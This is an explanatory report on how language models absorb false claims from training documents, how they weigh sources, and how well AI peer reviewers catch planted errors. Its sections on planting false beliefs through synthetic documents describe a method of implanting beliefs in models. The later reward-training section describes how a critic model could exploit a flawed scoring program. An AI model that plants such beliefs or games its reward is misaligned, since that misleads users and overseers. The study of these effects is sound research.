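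Some false claims were easier to teach than others. Before training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the false version of each claim in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests. Errors in published science are probably among the easier ones to teach, since referees would probably reject a claim as implausible as an inverse cube law of gravity.

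### When the model has to find the falsehood

One test by Slocum and colleagues resembles peer review. They gave each trained model a passage that assumed the planted claim and asked what in the passage was false. For all but the least plausible claims, the models typically failed to find the falsehood.

If a model has learned a false claim from published papers, it will probably fail to notice the error when it reviews another paper that relies on that claim. A second model trained on the same papers may miss it too, so adding more machine reviewers might not help. A model could also learn a mistaken criticism and raise it against every sound paper on the subject, though the researchers did not test this.

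The test covers only the planted claim. A model that misses it may still find errors in other subjects, and a normal training corpus would rarely repeat one claim as intensively. The result is therefore better evidence of specific blind spots than of a general loss of critical ability.

By contrast, the model that learned the inverse cube law used this false law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Asking for criticism can evidently bring out what a model learned earlier, at least when many documents state the correct claim, as they do for the law of gravity. The true result of a small drug trial may not appear in any document.

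Slocum and colleagues also told the models "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles, but this lowered belief only slightly. In another test, a second AI model argued against the claim for four turns. The trained models mostly held to the more plausible claims and often cited supporting details from the invented documents.

Longer reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and varied how long it reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the true and false versions during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer it described 350°F as common advice for baking cakes, then chose 450°F. Newer models reason at much greater length, so this result may not apply to them.

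### Respected names and warning labels

The documents in these experiments cited invented researchers and institutions. To test whether apparent credibility mattered, Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, to cite believable fictional ones, or to remove every name and affiliation. All three versions produced about the same level of belief.

Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic, so the change in style may not have been the cause.

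The researchers then added explicit warnings. Some documents began with a line stating that they were synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Others also listed which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in the blatant claims but had little or no effect on the others. The model still absorbed the documents' claims in training, even though it easily recognised the warning and identified such documents as false when asked directly whether they were trustworthy.

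This is the closest these experiments come to a retracted paper with a notice at the top. They suggest that a model could train on the notice and the paper together and still absorb the paper's claims, consistent with ChatGPT's tendency to endorse claims from retracted papers. The training objective may explain this. It penalizes the model for every token of the false text it fails to predict, even after a warning, so the model has to learn that text either way.

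Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that worked. They trained the model on conversations containing an instruction that said the claim was false but told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction, the model stopped acting as though the claim were true. They think the model had learned the claim as part of a role. The instruction worked less well at the top of ordinary documents, so it isn't a simple way to label a corpus of papers.

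### How a model can learn which source is reliable

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023), Krasheninnikov et al. found that labels can affect what a model learns. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases such as "xyz". Short definitions linked each alias to a person, and each definition began with one of two tags. The tags were random strings of letters, so the model could learn their meaning only from the experiment's data.

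Training had two stages:

| Stage | Tag | Example definition | Other training text about the alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | Answers that fit, such as that xyz was a queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Answers that don't fit, such as that abc lived in the UK |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

In the first stage, the reliable tag helped the model predict the answers to questions about an alias, and the unreliable tag did not. The second stage introduced new aliases with the same tags but no questions or answers, so the model could judge the new definitions only by what it had learned about the tags.

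The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases. The model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, used definitions with the reliable tag more often. It was more likely to answer as if bgn were Darwin than as if qwe were Curie. The difference was small but held up across 20 repetitions with different random aliases and tags.

The model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition almost equally well, so the prediction penalty didn't show which definitions it would use later. Similarly, a developer who saw that a model could predict retraction notices accurately wouldn't know whether it used them when answering questions about the papers.

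Krasheninnikov and colleagues also made the tags less reliable in the first stage. With perfectly reliable tags, every definition under the good tag was correct and every definition under the bad tag was wrong. As the researchers mixed in exceptions, the model distinguished less between the tags. At 50% reliability, when a definition was equally likely to be correct under either tag, the model treated them the same.

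When the tag was 95% reliable, it could outweigh direct evidence. For the aliases in the first stage, the model absorbed wrong definitions under the good tag more than correct definitions under the bad one. This happened even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted the wrong definitions. If the same applies to criticism, a model could learn to absorb an expert's occasional mistake and disregard a chatbot's occasional correct objection.

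One result remains unexplained. When the researchers introduced a third tag in the second stage and asked the model directly for the people's names, it did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. The model may have learned mainly to disregard the unreliable tag rather than to favour the reliable one. But when the researchers combined both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

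*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a stronger effect with a larger model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Two fictional news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the two sources. The researchers then tested which source's description the model gave for the other 20.

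| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model gave TechNews's version in the test |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model consistently followed TechNews even when TechNews was right only three quarters of the time. This was sensible, because TechNews was still more likely to be right about any individual chatbot. When TechNews was right half the time, neither source was better, and the model split its choices much more evenly between them.

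### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the Pythia model was trained on many cases in which a tag predicted the answers to later questions, while the documents by Slocum and colleagues gave no evidence that claims from well-known institutions were right more often than claims from unknown ones. The institutions' names could have helped only if the model had already learned of such a difference in pretraining and applied it to the new documents.

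*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies of invented people that attributed conflicting details to two sets of made-up newspapers. For some of the people, they added biographies that named no source and agreed with one set more often than the other. The model then tended to prefer that set's version for other people too. When the two sets had equal support, it showed almost no preference.

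The amount of text may also explain part of the difference. Slocum and colleagues changed the names in a full set of documents that all supported the same claim. A full set was enough to produce strong belief in most claims, so credible names could add little. The aliases had only brief definitions, so a tag could have more effect. Repeating the test of names with about 2,000 documents, when belief is only beginning to form, would help separate the two explanations.

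Direct conflict between texts could also matter. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the model equal numbers of conflicting biographies in different styles. It preferred details from newspaper-style text to those from social media posts in 61% of comparisons, and details from correctly spelled text to those from misspelled text in 60%. Slocum and colleagues never trained a model on documents that disagreed with each other, so their results might not have revealed a similar preference.

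These preferences could favour machine-written criticism, because chatbots write formally and rarely misspell words. A careful objection in awkward English might influence a model less than a mistaken one in polished English. The effect of style looks modest, though. In Krestnikov's experiment, raising the false share from 50% to 60% raised the model's preference for the false answers from roughly even to 72%, a larger shift than Li and colleagues found for style. The models and tasks were very different, so the comparison is rough.

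A learned preference for reliable sources also has a weakness. In all of these experiments, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training data, even if that data is wrong. By this standard, a chatbot that repeats the majority view would look more reliable than an expert who rightly disputes a popular finding. If machine-written criticism became common enough, it could change which human critics a model learned to follow.

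### Weighing sources in a prompt

A user can also give a model a paper and its criticism in the same prompt. The model can then use both texts in its answer, even if it learned neither in training.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 openly available models from four families handle this situation. They showed each model two tables about an invented person, place or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured how much the choice changed when they added the sources:

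source preference = P(version A, with sources shown) − P(version A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 50% without sources, and 58% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B. Its preference for the agency is then 8 percentage points. The researchers showed each of 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders, because many models favour whatever comes first or last.

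Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and 11 of the 13 ranked both above individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect, so adding "Professor" to a critic's name would probably make little difference.

Repetition could reverse this ranking. Schuster and colleagues put a government agency on one side and social media users on the other, then presented the social media version in three ways:

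| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

A second independent source should count for more than a second copy from the same source, but the models did almost the opposite. Copying one user's table made all 13 models prefer it to the government's, but naming a second user who agreed did not change the preference for the government's table. If a prompt contains an expert's review and three chatbot reviews that make the same complaint, a model may therefore give the complaint too much weight because it appears three times.

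Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced this effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning reduced it more. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also told it to consider credibility. In comparisons between governments and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. Every test used short tables and two possible answers, so the method may not work as well on long reviews.

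The order of the sources can also affect a model's answer. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models conflicting answers from real sources, such as Encyclopaedia Britannica and Reddit, and found that no model consistently followed the more reliable source. Llama 3.3 70B was 9 to 24 percentage points more accurate when Britannica came before Reddit, while GPT-4o was 7 to 22 points less accurate in that order. There was no clear difference for o3-mini.

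Putting a claim in a prompt still has one advantage over training on it, because the model can identify the claim's source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave Qwen3-8B false claims in its prompt. When the model went along with a claim, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Copies trained on documents about a claim presented it as their own knowledge and gave it up less readily when a user pushed back.

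A method that translates a model's internal activity into words showed a similar difference inside the models. When the original model processed a false claim in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often. They appeared much less often in models trained on the claim, which fits with Llama's failure to find planted falsehoods when asked to criticise a text.

Training can also remove this difference between prompts and learned knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim stated before each one. They then gave it a new false claim in its prompt. On simple questions, it treated the claim as its own knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. Developers who train a model on papers and criticism in a fixed format could accidentally teach it a similar habit.

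### An illustration with 1,000 papers

Even a model that weighed every source perfectly would learn less from criticism if much of it were unrelated to a paper's quality. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

Suppose that 20% of papers are flawed. Experts criticise 60% of the flawed papers and 10% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio of a criticism is how much more often it appears when a paper is flawed than when it is sound:

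likelihood ratio = 60% ÷ 10% = 6

Before any criticism, the odds that a paper is flawed are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 1.5, so a criticism raises the probability that the paper is flawed from 20% to 60%.

Now suppose that machines also criticise half of all papers, chosen without regard to quality or to what the experts did. The experts miss 40% of flawed papers, and the machines criticise half of those, so 80% of flawed papers now receive some criticism. Of the 90% of sound papers that experts leave alone, the machines also criticise half, which brings the total for sound papers to 55%:

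likelihood ratio = 80% ÷ 55% ≈ 1.45

Anyone who can't tell the two kinds of criticism apart now learns very little from a criticism, because a criticised paper has about a 27% chance of being flawed, compared with 20% for papers in general.

| Criticism received | Flawed papers (of 200) | Sound papers (of 800) | Chance that the paper is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From experts, before machines join in | 120 | 80 | 60% |
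| From anyone, after machines join in | 160 | 440 | 27% |
| With a trustworthy expert label | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| With an expert label that 10% of machine criticisms also carry | 124 | 116 | 52% |

The experts are as accurate as before, and all their criticisms are still in the corpus. A trustworthy label restores the ratio of 6 because it lets a reader or a model separate these criticisms from the rest. Even an imperfect label is far more informative than none. In the last row, one machine criticism in ten falsely carries the label, and the chance falls from 60% to 52%.

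Machine reviewers do find some real errors, so it is harsh to assume that they criticise papers at random. If they criticised 60% of flawed papers and 40% of sound ones, a criticism from an unknown source would raise the chance of a flaw to 31%. A reader can learn much more by checking the criticism itself, for example by adding up a disputed table. The likelihood ratio, here 60 to 40, matters most for short letters and vague reviews that leave little to check.

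A label in the data also helps only if the model learns to use it. Results from Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model could learn this if expert criticisms in the corpus reliably predicted later corrections or retractions. Warnings failed in experiments by Slocum and colleagues, which suggests that a label without such a pattern may achieve little. Whether source labels work in pretraining large models is a separate question.

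Repetition would make the problem worse. Suppose a machine criticism has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and three chatbots make the same one because they learned from similar data. If they always agree, the second and third add no information, and the chance of a flaw rises from 20% to 27%. A model that treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and get 46%.

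## Do models trained on reviews learn to find errors or only to sound critical?

Models fine-tuned on peer reviews have found very few of the errors that researchers planted in papers to test them. The best general-purpose models find most such errors, especially with good instructions. The fine-tuned models are also much smaller, so this doesn't prove that reviews teach a model only to sound critical. But in the closest comparison between a fine-tuned reviewer and its original version, training on reviews made the model worse at finding problems in code, contracts and stories.

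### What would show that a critic has substance

A critic has substance if its criticism changes when the paper's soundness changes. Take the drug trial whose table counts eleven patients twice. If someone corrects the table, the complaint should disappear from the review, and if someone restores the mistake, the complaint should return. If someone only changes American spelling to British, the review should stay much the same. This gives a simple measure:

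effect of a flaw = (average change in the review after adding a flaw) − (average change after a harmless edit)

The second term is there because a model's reviews of the same paper vary even when nothing important has changed.

Many tests of AI reviewers measure how closely their reviews resemble human ones. Resemblance can't show whether a model has found real problems in a paper, because much of what human reviewers write would suit almost any paper. Suppose that 60% of human reviews at a conference ask for more experiments. A model that always asks for more experiments will match the human reviews on that point 60% of the time without reading the results, and its score would be the same if every table were false.

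A test that scores models on their similarity to human reviewers can penalise a model for catching an error that all the reviewers missed. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of planted errors, cites controlled studies in which human experts missed major errors and recommended accepting the flawed papers.

*OpenReviewer* (2024), which introduced a model fine-tuned on reviews, contains an example of the problem. A language model compared one review by OpenReviewer and one by GPT-4o with expert reviews. It preferred OpenReviewer's, partly because GPT-4o's review "introduces additional points" that the experts had not emphasised. This explanation is based on agreement with the experts, so the extra points counted against GPT-4o whether or not they were correct.

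### Breaking a paper's logic

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, measured the effect of a flaw directly. They sampled 156 papers from major AI and language-processing conferences and assumed that most were sound because the conferences had accepted them. They used 18 to develop their method and kept 133 of the rest for the final test.

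For each paper, a language model first mapped how the results supported the conclusions and how the conclusions supported the main findings. It then broke this chain in up to three ways, each in a separate copy of the paper:

- It overstated a finding. One paper claimed that its speech model beat text-only models and earlier speech models, and the altered copy claimed that it beat "all existing models".
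- It added a result to a conclusion that no experiment in the paper supported.
- It changed a result so that the conclusion no longer followed. In a paper on ChatGPT's assessments of personality, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

The model edited only the passages that depended on the broken link, and kept the style and topic the same. The researchers also made harmless copies with British spelling, small language errors, a different layout, or sentences switched between active and passive voice. This gave them 391 flawed copies and 540 harmless ones.

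One of the altered papers was about "masked thought", which trains language models on mathematics by hiding some of the reasoning steps in the examples. The original reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 5%. The altered copy adds "an even greater improvement of 7%", a figure that didn't come from any experiment. A careful reviewer would check the results, see that the 7% isn't there, and object.

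Dycke and Gurevych compared the reviews of the original and altered papers on three measures. With invented numbers, a reviewer that noticed the missing experiment might produce these changes:

| Measure | Original paper | Altered paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments about the research logic | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Share of judgements that are positive | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Overall score | 6 | 5 | −1 |

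If the copy with British spelling produced almost no change, the missing experiment would be the likely cause.

The researchers tested 12 AI reviewers. Nine were general models given a short or a detailed prompt, one was a system of several copies of a model working together, and two, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, were fine-tuned on peer reviews. For all 12, flawed logic affected none of the three measures significantly more than harmless edits did.

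To check that the test could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych created an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score. This reviewer differed significantly on all three measures. They also ranked the reviewers by the ratio of a flaw's effect to the usual variation after harmless edits. The artificial reviewer scored 1.70, Reviewer2 came next with 0.13, and DeepReviewer scored 0.04.

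These results rule out reliable detection, but the models may still have detected some flaws. A system that detected one flaw in ten and responded as strongly as the artificial reviewer would score about 0.17. Its score would probably be lower, because its reviews would normally vary more than those of the artificial reviewer, which only paraphrased an existing review. An effect that small might not reach statistical significance.

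Some of the flaws were also debatable. Human annotators judged that 90% of a sample of edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed only weakly about which ones did. The experiment didn't include human reviewers, who might also overlook a single unsupported sentence. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

The harmless edits, however, had a surprisingly large effect. When the researchers compared DeepReviewer's reviews of an original paper and a harmlessly edited copy, only 27% of the distinct points appeared in both reviews. The figure was 57% for GPT-4o-mini, the most consistent model. Many of the criticisms therefore depended on details of wording and layout that don't affect whether the paper is right.

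### 357 planted errors

A more direct test is to plant a specific error and check whether the review mentions it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a November 2026 study that also measured how much AI reviewers overlap in the mistakes they catch. They used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all posted online after the tested models' training cutoffs. For each paper, they prepared one clean copy and three copies with up to four planted errors each, 357 errors in total.

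The errors were of four types and three levels of severity. These are examples of the mildest and most severe levels:

| Type | Subtle error | Blatant error |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A figure from a cited paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | A cited upper limit on cosmic-ray energy becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | A value of 0.34 in the abstract becomes 0.35 | Two parts of a whole make up 40% and 75% of it |
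| Mathematics | A minor term has the wrong sign | An equation adds quantities with incompatible units |
| General | "Affect" replaces "effect" | The abstract contradicts the rest of the paper |

An error of middling severity appeared in an altered copy of a paper on gravitational waves. In the original, a new method was about 200 times faster and cut a calculation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The altered copy changed the 4 minutes to 6. A reviewer could catch the error by dividing 780 minutes (13 hours) by 6, which gives a speedup of only 130 times.

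The researchers tested 12 systems. Some received a one-sentence request to write a referee report, while others received almost 6,000 words of instructions.

| System | Errors found in astrophysics | Errors found in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
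| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

OpenReviewer-8B is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. It found 5 of the 357 errors, including only 3 of the 180 in machine learning, the field it was trained on.

OpenReviewer missed nearly all of the blatant errors, not just misspelled words, which a conference reviewer can't fairly be expected to report in full. The format of an ordinary review can't fully explain this, because GPT-5.5 found more than 60% of the errors when asked only for a referee report.

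A critic could find every error by objecting to everything, so Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review the clean copies and calculated what share of its objections were clearly false. OpenReviewer and the PaperAudit-Bench detector had the highest false-positive rates in both fields, so excessive caution doesn't explain why they found so few errors. The other nine systems all stayed below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, six of them stayed below 10%, and the three general models with detailed instructions ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%.

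Objections to a paper's mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These rates are less certain than the detection rates, because the researchers checked the objections with the mathematics module of Skepthical, one of the tested systems, and no person reviewed the results.

Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical themselves, and its four modules match the four types of error in the test, which could give it an advantage. But they fixed its design before the astrophysics papers appeared, and they report that GPT-5.5 found slightly more errors in machine learning. With a shorter, 471-word prompt, GPT-5.5 came within two percentage points of Skepthical in both fields.

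The detection rates may be slightly too high for all systems. One of the researchers judged 132 cases from a single paper without seeing the judging models' verdicts, and reached the same verdict in 127. In the other five, the judging models had counted an error as found when the researcher thought the system had missed it.

### Is the training to blame, or the size?

OpenReviewer has 8 billion parameters, almost certainly far fewer than the leading general models. Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built on, might have missed the errors just as often before it was trained on reviews. Running the original Llama model on the same papers would test this, but Zubeldia and colleagues did not include it.

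The PaperAudit-Bench detector makes size a more plausible explanation. It has 14 billion parameters and comes from a project on finding errors in papers, not on imitating reviewers, but it still found less than 3% of the errors.

*PaperCritic* (2026) makes the missing comparison for a different model, Qwen3-4B. It fine-tuned the model on ICLR reviews, then trained it further with rewards for good criticism. It tested the original model and both trained versions on code changes, legal contracts and stories. Recall is the share of the expected problems that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of its comments that identify such a problem.

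| Version of Qwen3-4B | Code: recall | Code: precision | Contracts: recall | Contracts: precision | Stories: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 7.7% | 15.0% | 13.7% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuned on reviews | 1.0% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 74.0% |
| Then trained with rewards | 17.0% | 8.3% | 37.3% | 14.7% | 90.0% |

All three versions are the same size, so size can't explain the drop after fine-tuning. The drop is the best evidence that imitating reviews can make a model worse at finding problems. But none of these tests used scientific papers, and *PaperCritic* reports that fine-tuning made a larger version of the model better at reviewing papers. One possible explanation is that the fine-tuned model kept much of its ability to find problems, but training only on ICLR reviews gave it a habit of making ICLR-style comments, which gets in the way when it reviews a contract.

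Dycke and Gurevych also tested Phi-4, the Microsoft model from which DeepReviewer was fine-tuned. On their scale, DeepReviewer scored 0.04, while Phi-4 scored 0.07 with a short prompt and 0.03 with a detailed one. Neither model reacted significantly to the flaws, so the differences mean little.

*REVIEWGROUNDER* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in favour of fine-tuning. A language model scored reviews from 0 to 2 on how well they backed their criticism with evidence. The larger DeepReviewer scored 0.35, compared with 0.14 for Qwen3-32B and 0.11 for GPT-4.1, neither of which was fine-tuned on reviews. DeepReviewer had also been trained on artificial examples of reasoning, which may have helped. The scoring checklists were partly based on human reviews, so a model could score higher by raising the same points as the human reviewers.

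The same study also scored false or contradictory claims, from 0 for none to −2 for severe ones. All four fine-tuned reviewers did worse than all four general models. CycleReviewer-70B had the worst average, −0.64, and is more than twice as large as Qwen3-32B, which averaged −0.15. So small size can't explain every weakness of fine-tuned reviewers, though CycleReviewer also uses an older base model.

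### Resembling a reviewer and finding mistakes

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested how closely AI reviews resembled human ones and, separately, how many errors the AI reviews caught. They planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 conference papers, one in each copy. They also mapped the claims and evidence in each paper to measure how close a contradiction was to a main claim.

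The researchers compared three existing systems with their own, called MLR, which goes through a paper three times before writing a review. AgentReview, which simulates reviewers, authors and the person who makes the final decision, produced the text most similar to human reviews. But when each system could write several reviews of a paper, MLR caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as any of the other three.

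Part of this advantage came from the underlying model. MLR used Anthropic's Claude, while the other systems used OpenAI models. When the researchers put the same Claude model into the simplest of the other systems, that system caught many more contradictions, though still fewer than MLR. A developer who chose a system for its human-like text would have passed over the one that found the most errors. The experiment doesn't show what training on reviews does, because none of the four systems was fine-tuned on them.

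The contradictions may also have been easier to spot than real mistakes. In a sample of 50, human raters thought that 34% did not fit well with the surrounding sentences. Teo and colleagues therefore also used real papers that their authors had withdrawn because of errors. MLR identified the exact error in 16% of them and AgentReview in 6%. Counting similar concerns as well raised the rates to 26% and 18%, which narrowed the gap from 10 percentage points to 8.

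The systems ranked differently when similarity was measured by scores. MLR's scores followed human scores more closely than AgentReview's did at all three conferences tested. A system's scores can match human judgments of which papers are good even when its reviews discuss different strengths and weaknesses.

Some machine criticism describes faults that aren't there. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepReviewer frequently criticizes papers for omitting parameters that they state. We would expect this mistake from a model that has learned how often reviewers ask for missing details but not how to check whether they are missing. If 30% of papers omit a setting and the model always says it is missing, the criticism is false for the other 70%.

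The evidence for this is weak. It comes from a language model's summary of the reasons another model gave for preferring one review to another, with no count of how often the mistake occurred. Goyal and colleagues also built ScholarPeer, the system that won the comparison.

They measured how much three reviews of the same paper differed, on a scale where 0 means the reviews have the same meaning. The fine-tuned reviewers scored 0.01 or 0.02, general models scored between 0.21 and 0.25, and human reviewers scored 0.43. A reviewer that found the same real error every time would also score low, so low variety isn't necessarily a fault. But for DeepReviewer, the result is hard to reconcile with the large changes Dycke and Gurevych saw in its reviews after harmless edits. Its reviews may keep the same topics and phrasing while the specific complaints change.

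### Instructions, code and cited papers

General models find many more errors when told what to look for. Xi and colleagues cite an early study of 13 papers in which models often missed flaws when asked to review a paper but did better when asked to find errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured the effect of the instructions with Claude Code, an agent that can run programs. With the one-sentence request, it found 28.8% of the errors in astrophysics and 34.4% in machine learning, compared with 61.0% and 73.3% when the same model and tools were used with the detailed instructions.

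Records of the astrophysics runs help explain the difference. Claude Code wrote and ran 21 substantial Python scripts to check the papers when it had the detailed instructions, but with the one-sentence request and the same tools, it read each paper and replied without writing any. Evidently, a model can be able to find an error but not use that ability when someone asks for an ordinary review. This may matter for training on reviews, because a published review usually contains the complaint but not the calculation behind it.

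The 471-word prompt, which mainly listed the four types of error with examples, produced most of the improvement. It also led to more false objections in astrophysics, where the three general models' false-positive rates rose from 1–9% with the one-sentence request to 17–27%. With the full instructions, the rates were 3–6%. In machine learning, the full instructions brought no such improvement over the 471-word prompt.

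Running code helped most when there were calculations to check. With the same model and detailed instructions, access to tools raised detection of numerical errors in astrophysics papers by 12 percentage points and of mathematical errors by 16 points. It made no clear difference for machine learning papers, which contained fewer equations.

Citation errors usually require a different check, so Skepthical downloads the cited papers and compares them with the claims that cite them. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code with detailed instructions. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers too, but it never did. In machine learning, Skepthical had no advantage, probably because the general models had already learned much of the cited work in training.

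Some errors are hard to find even with good instructions. Xi and colleagues planted 713 errors that undermined important claims in papers accepted by ICML 2025, and filtered out trivial edits. They asked five leading models of the time to list the passages most likely to contain an error.

| Model | Error among the top 3 passages | Error among the top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
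| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

A person who used GPT-5 to check 100 of these papers would read up to 1,000 passages to find about 39 errors. These rates are lower than those for GPT-5.5 in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, which used newer models and included some easy errors, such as misspelled words. The best systems' 60% to 80% detection rate in that study is therefore a poor guide to how many serious errors they would catch in other papers.

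### Rewarding a critic for being right

Fine-tuning on reviews rewards a model for predicting what a reviewer wrote. Reinforcement learning can reward it for something else, because the model writes several answers, a program scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this method, describes its use in mathematics and programming, where the scoring program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the model's code on tests.

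A scientific review has no answer key, so early systems rewarded things that were easier to check. *ReviewRL* (2025) describes reviewing as a "non-verifiable problem" in which only the numerical rating can be partly checked. Its rule-based rewards depended on matching human ratings and using the right format, and a model could earn both without finding an error. Remor, another 2025 system, rewards criticism, relevance and useful suggestions, according to the survey by Wu and colleagues.

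Later systems tie the review more closely to the paper. *REM-CTX* (2026) also rewards a review for matching separate information about the paper's figures and originality, though a review can discuss the right figure and still misread it. The system draws on 234 papers, 80 of them in biology, so it is less limited to computer science than most.

*ProReviewer* (2026) trains a model to search a paper, read particular sections and record evidence from them in a log. It used 4,011 ICLR submissions and matched each review to the version of the paper the reviewer had read. Searching could prevent many false complaints about missing parameters, since the model can check for a parameter before reporting it missing.

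Planted errors could provide the missing answer key, because the researchers know exactly what is wrong. The reward also has to discourage a model from objecting to everything, as Gemma nearly did when it reported "clear errors" in 99% of papers. A common solution is the F1 score, which is high only when both precision and recall are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a paper contains four planted errors. One critic makes 40 objections and catches all four errors, for 100% recall, 10% precision and an F1 score of 18%. Another makes five objections and catches three, for 75% recall, 60% precision and an F1 score of 67%. Training that rewards F1 would favour the second critic.

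*PaperCritic* uses an F1 reward of this kind, based on how much a review covers and whether its points are sound and substantive. After this training, Qwen3-4B found about twice as many problems in code as the original model and two and a half times as many in contracts. Precision hardly changed, at 8.3% for code and 14.7% for contracts, so individual comments were only slightly more reliable. Because the reward was for the quality of a review's points, the result is only indirect evidence about training on planted errors.

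Training for error detection may also fail to carry over to new kinds of error. PaperAudit-Bench trained its detector with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, yet the detector found almost none of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted. A model could learn to spot signs that a particular program inserted an error, such as an awkward sentence in an otherwise fluent paragraph, without learning to check a paper's reasoning.

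Scoring mistakes can cause similar trouble. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the outcome of training depends less on how often the scoring program is wrong than on whether the model can exploit its mistakes. If the program rejected one correct objection in ten at random, the model could still learn from the other nine. But if it accepted any objection that cited an equation by number, the model could earn the reward by citing equations without checking them. Adding copies of the papers without the planted errors would help, because any objection to a planted error would be false for those copies, however precise it sounded.

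## Can data filters keep real criticism and remove the imitation?

Today's filters probably can't keep real criticism while removing the imitation, because they select text by its language, form and style without checking its claims. An AI-text detector could remove much of the machine-written criticism, but it would discard the correct criticisms along with the mistaken ones. No published study appears to have measured what any filter does to peer reviews, letters or retraction notices, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary web pages.

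### What filters measure

A quality filter is a rule or classifier that determines which documents stay in a training corpus. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran five common filters on the same random sample of Common Crawl. Three were single rules, and two were complete procedures used to build well-known corpora.

| Filter | What a page needs to pass | Share of text kept |
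|---|---|---|
| English | A language classifier rates it as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Common words | At least two uses of words such as "the", "of" and "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | All three rules above and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb's rules, no duplicates, and a high score from a quality classifier | 2.1% |

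The complaint about the eleven patients in the drug trial would pass the first three filters even if the reader had misread the table, because it is in English, uses common words and doesn't repeat itself.

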